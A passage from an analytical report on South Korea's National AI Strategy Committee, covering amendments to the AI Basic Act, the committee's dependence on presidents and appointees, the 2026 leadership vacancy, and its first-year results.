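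Members of the National Assembly have proposed both tightening and loosening the law. An (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that could threaten national security or public safety. Another, from the small Progressive Party, would add AI that assigns and manages workers to the high-impact list, and a third would protect children. Others would exempt companies from labelling images that AI had only touched up, or make it easier to train AI on non-personal data.

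The Progressive Party's bill comes closest to what the unions among the 17 groups care about. The committee can recommend such changes, but the National Assembly decides whether to make them. The framework the committee adopted in November 2026 encourages ministries to amend existing laws first.

Chang also objects to the speed at which the National Assembly passed the special act on data centres. She says the committee for science and communications passed the bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment. AI Civil Action heard of the bill only after it had passed committee, and the plenary adopted it within days. The National AI Strategy Committee did not control that timetable.

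### An ethics committee, and the pace of AI development

Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a non-profit association for AI ethics, called for a separate national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office to act as a control tower for ethics. Jeon made the proposal in an interview with the news site Pressian, *"한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야"* (2026), published on 4 December. A scandal over AI cheating in the university entrance exam prompted the interview. Despite warnings about devices such as smart glasses and a meeting of the education authorities in July, countermeasures came only a week before the exam.

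Jeon says the Act's penalties are too light and that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China. But Jeon proposes starting with voluntary guidelines and reserving legal penalties for serious abuse, such as deepfake sex crimes or killer robots.

A separate committee would have one clear advantage, which is that its members would not also be responsible for making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The case for putting it under the prime minister's office is weaker, because the shift to AI is already one of the prime minister's core tasks and the committee would answer to another office charged with promoting AI. It would also add to the number of authorities, which companies already complain about. Without powers over the science ministry, it could warn about smart glasses but could not make anyone act on the warning.

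Some large American technology companies have raised the question of whether AI development should slow down. Park (박, 2026), in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, reports on a seminar the National AI Strategy Committee held on 1 October. The committee proposed to keep developing advanced models while speeding up verification, control and security even more. Ha conceded that advances in AI had increased the risks, but said South Korea's own safe frontier AI was "essential" to reaching the top three.

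There is a case for pressing ahead, since South Korea is trying to catch up with the United States and China, and pausing its own AI development would do little to slow them. But so far the promise to develop AI has much more support behind it than the promise to verify and control it. The AI Action Plan gives the science ministry a firm target for acquiring processors. For verification and control, companies still face only a safety duty with a very high threshold, voluntary ethics principles and a fine that a large company would barely notice.

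The Digital Justice Network announced that the AI Civil Action coalition would hold a forum in Seoul on 6 November 2026, titled "Stop runaway AI", with sessions on the public interest and accountability. The committee held its third full meeting in Seoul the same day.

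## Dependence on the president and on a few appointees

Companies and civic groups both want the committee to change how ministries behave over several years, but its predecessors rarely had that much time. Each of the last three presidents set up a new committee for digital or AI policy within five months of taking office, and each new committee displaced an older one.

### Three presidents, four committees

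| Committee | President | Start | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee | Moon Jae-in | September 2017 | Decree | Closed in 2022 |
| Digital Platform Government Committee | Yoon Suk Yeol | September 2022 | Decree | Lost its seat on the AI committee in September 2025 |
| National AI Committee | Yoon Suk Yeol | September 2024 | Decree | Replaced in September 2025; staff, budget and resolutions carried over |
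| National AI Strategy Committee | Lee Jae Myung | September 2025 | Decree, then the AI Basic Act from January 2026 | Still at work |

Moon's committee dealt with digital change in general, but AI had become a large part of its work by its third term, in March 2020. Bu describes it in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* as an inter-ministerial AI committee that coordinated how ministries followed up the 2019 national AI strategy. The present committee plays a similar role for the AI Action Plan. Moon's committee had 26 members, 20 from outside government, and one of those 20, Yoon Sung-ro, chaired it instead of the president.

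The committee closed in the year Yoon Suk Yeol took office. His first committee was meant to connect the government's online services and data, so AI strategy had no presidential committee of its own until he created one in 2024.

Yoon's committee lasted less than a year. Its private members had two-year terms, Asia Business Daily reported, but they served about eleven months. The National Assembly impeached Yoon in December 2024 for declaring martial law, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee won the election that June. Lee's decree then ended the members' terms.

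The change of president affected appointees more than policies. Lee kept Yoon's aim of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers. On its first day, according to Yoo, the new committee approved a plan to reopen bidding for a private partner in the National AI Computing Center, a project the old committee had backed. But the government did not adopt the AI Action Plan until 17 months after Yoon had launched a committee to set national AI strategy, and the change of president must account for part of that delay.

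### What a new president could change

Lee could easily replace Yoon's committee because it rested on a decree. The AI Basic Act has made such a replacement harder. As first passed, the Act allowed a committee of up to 45 members with one vice chair, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary on the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice's electronic portal. Lee's decree provided for 50 members and up to three vice chairs, so his committee would have broken the law as soon as the Act took effect.

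The National Assembly prevented this by amending the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. The amendment wrote the committee's reorganisation into law (Yoo 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*) and widened its membership (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). A new president would now need the National Assembly to change the law to rename or abolish the committee.

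It is less clear whether the committee will expire by itself. Neither Digital Policy Alert's summary of the 2025 decree nor the Vietnamese summary of the Act mentions an expiry date, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles has no heading for one. But an expiry clause is usually a single line inside a longer article, so its absence from these sources is weak evidence. South Korea's general law on government committees requires an expiry date at most five years away, unless there is a clear reason to keep the body permanently. A five-year limit counted from the start of the Act would end in January 2031, about seven months after Lee's term ends. The next president could then let the committee lapse instead of abolishing it.

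A future president who dislikes the committee could appoint private members and a vice chair with little influence and make the real decisions with the AI secretary. The president could also create another committee by decree and focus on that one instead. The full committee met only three times in its first fourteen months, so even neglect might be hard to notice.

The statute's protection also depends on who controls the National Assembly. Lee's party has a majority and turned his decree into statute in less than four months. A future president with a majority could repeal the statute about as quickly. It would be an obstacle for a president without one, which is worth having after what happened in 2025. The statute protects the committee's existence, but critics also worry about whether anyone is there to run it.

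### The vacancy of 2026

The two people who ran AI policy day to day began to leave fourteen weeks after the Act took effect. Lee's Democratic Party wanted both to run in the parliamentary by-elections of 3 June.

- **29 April:** Ha Jung-woo leaves as AI secretary.
- **6 May:** Im Mun-young leaves as full-time vice chair.
- **14 May:** The committee announces that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon will fill in as vice chair.
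- **17 June:** Reports name a favourite for AI secretary, Lee Ki-hyuk of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS).
- **2 July:** The search for an AI secretary is reportedly back at the beginning.
- **30 August:** President Lee names Ha as vice chair and Lee Hae-min as AI secretary.

Im won a seat in Gwangju and stayed in the National Assembly. Ha came back to AI policy in Im's old job.

DigitalToday reported that Bae would serve as the "full-time" vice chair, though a minister running a large ministry could hardly do the job full-time. The 2025 decree had made the post full-time so that someone from outside the ministries could give it all their attention. Bae's appointment gave the committee a leader with authority over officials, but the committee lost the independence the post was meant to provide.

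The vacancy in the AI secretary's post probably did more harm to coordination, because it left the chief AI officers' council without its usual chair. According to Shin & Kim, the decree lets the president choose the council's chair from the committee's members, so he could have asked someone else to lead it. But a temporary chair would have had less standing with the ministries than an official who works beside the president.

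### What critics say the gap cost

By 6 August the AI secretary's post had been empty for 100 days. Park reported growing concern in industry and universities that South Korea could not reach the top three without changes. Governments in Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Japan, as well as the United States and China, were working with their companies to advance AI. Park also reported difficulties with overseas projects. These are a plausible result of the vacancy, because such projects need someone whom foreign companies know. Ha and Im had met Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, together before they left.

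A month earlier, Yu Seon-hee (유선희, 2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가*, had contrasted the government's talk of AI as a core national task with its failure to find anyone to lead it. The criticism is fair, because the government knew the date of the by-elections and could have had successors ready when it let both officials go.

Lee Seung-hyun writes that while both posts were empty, the industry moved from chatbots to agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. South Korea's strategy documents were still based on the assumption that a person asks and AI answers. In his view, the state should pay for tasks an agent completes instead of for software licences, and security rules should cover the identity and permissions of agents as well as human users.

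His best example is the public data portal, which the government had recently relaunched. A person still has to search it by keyword, apply for data and download files. Someone planning to open a shop cannot have an AI agent collect permit records and foot traffic figures. He concludes that the country can make up for the lost months only by moving faster.

These are good arguments for revising the strategy, but they don't show that the vacancy made it outdated. The AI Action Plan was only two months old when Ha left, and it could already have covered agents. A full team might have revised the plan by August, or might have been busy carrying it out.

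The comparison with foreign progress has a similar weakness. In *국가인공지능'성과'위원회*, a column on Ha's return, Park (박, 2026) notes that the United States and China sped up during the gap, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Those companies would have released their models whoever was advising the South Korean president. The vacancy also cannot explain why 38 of the plan's recommendations needed more work in the first quarter, since both officials were still in their posts then.

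### The same few people

When Park wrote in August, Ha was already the most likely candidate for vice chair, even though critics had complained of a "revolving door", the phrase Koreans use for governments that keep moving the same people from post to post. Ha was apparently already in line for a senior post in June, when Jang (장, 2026), in *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported that he was a leading candidate to become minister for small business. Others expected him to become vice chair or to head a committee on regional development.

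Jang also reports criticism that former staff of a single company kept getting posts in AI and digital policy. Ha and Han Seong-sook, then the nominee for prime minister, both came from Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. The government says it wants fair competition in AI, so it has to show that Naver gets no special treatment.

Choosing an outsider would also have been complicated. Lee Ki-hyuk had a strong network among start-ups, but an industry source told Jang that Lee's AWS background could be a burden. The government wants South Korea to depend less on foreign AI, and AWS is one of the largest foreign suppliers. The post eventually went to Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer who had led work on the AI Basic Act as a member of the National Assembly.

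There is a good case for appointing experienced people. Ha knew the ministries and the plan, and a newcomer would have needed months to learn both. Lee Seung-hyun, who criticises the vacancy, says the new appointees have already proved their ability. But Ha now has to judge policies he helped design. According to Jang, Ha's work as AI secretary centred on home-grown AI models and national strategy, and the committee now checks how well that strategy is working.

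The committee also had a possible successor in Park Tae-woong, who headed its subcommittee on AI in public services. In June, Jang named him as the favourite to replace Im. Appointing him then would have shortened the gap by more than two months and filled the post with someone who had not just come from the president's office.

Ha responded to the doubts by saying that strategy is only the beginning and that he would prove himself by what he achieved. On the day of his appointment, Money Today reported, he wrote on social media that citizens would feel the results quickly. Results would help his case, but they would not stop the same thing from happening again. Parties will again be looking for well-known candidates for the next general election, which is due in April 2028.

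### What carried on without them

The government can fairly say that work continued after Im left. Bae chaired a steering committee meeting on 14 May, eight days later. DigitalToday reported that the committee would keep to its fortnightly schedule and that Bae promised to continue its work as a control tower "in a stable manner". This was a statement of intent at the start of his time in charge, so it is weak evidence of what happened over the next three months.

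The agenda is better evidence, because the meeting discussed the common approach to AI legislation that the full committee adopted in November, under Ha. This important work therefore survived two changes of vice chair, although adoption came almost six months after the May meeting.

The steering committee also discussed the results of its help with planning AI research projects for the 2027 budget. It decided to extend this help to non-research spending and to look for overlapping projects. This work is useful and would have been hard to postpone because the yearly budget has fixed deadlines.

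The large projects moved ahead too. Even Park's critical article in August reported that the president was pursuing the three mega-projects, and that the science ministry had started on the computing center and on "AI for everyone", a project to give all citizens access to AI. This progress is a weak defence of the committee, because the projects could continue with the president and the ministry running them, and the committee's leadership made little difference.

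### The first anniversary

Ha had been vice chair for nine days when he presented the committee's first-year results on 8 September 2026. He had been closely involved as AI secretary for much of that year, but the committee had done its work under Im and Bae.

Ha described the committee's first year as a time of laying foundations, according to NewsTomato's *국가AI전략위 출범 1년…"AI 풀스택 생태계 구축"* (2026). The committee said its subcommittees had checked progress on the plan's tasks and worked out policies in fields including industry, education and defence. *국가AI전략위 출범 1년…AI 정책 '실행'으로 전환* (Edaily, 2026) reports that the committee would now turn to execution. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (Park [박], 2026) reports that Ha promised changes people would notice, for example in how the state handles petitions and taxes.

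A new committee can reasonably spend most of its first year on foundations. But the AI Action Plan set most of its deadlines in 2026, so execution should have been well under way by September.

Ha also raised the goal to making South Korea an "irreplaceable" part of the world's AI supply chain, according to Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026). The country's memory chips give it a good start. But it is harder to tell whether a country is irreplaceable than whether it has reached third place, so it will be harder to hold the committee, or whoever is running it by then, to the promise.
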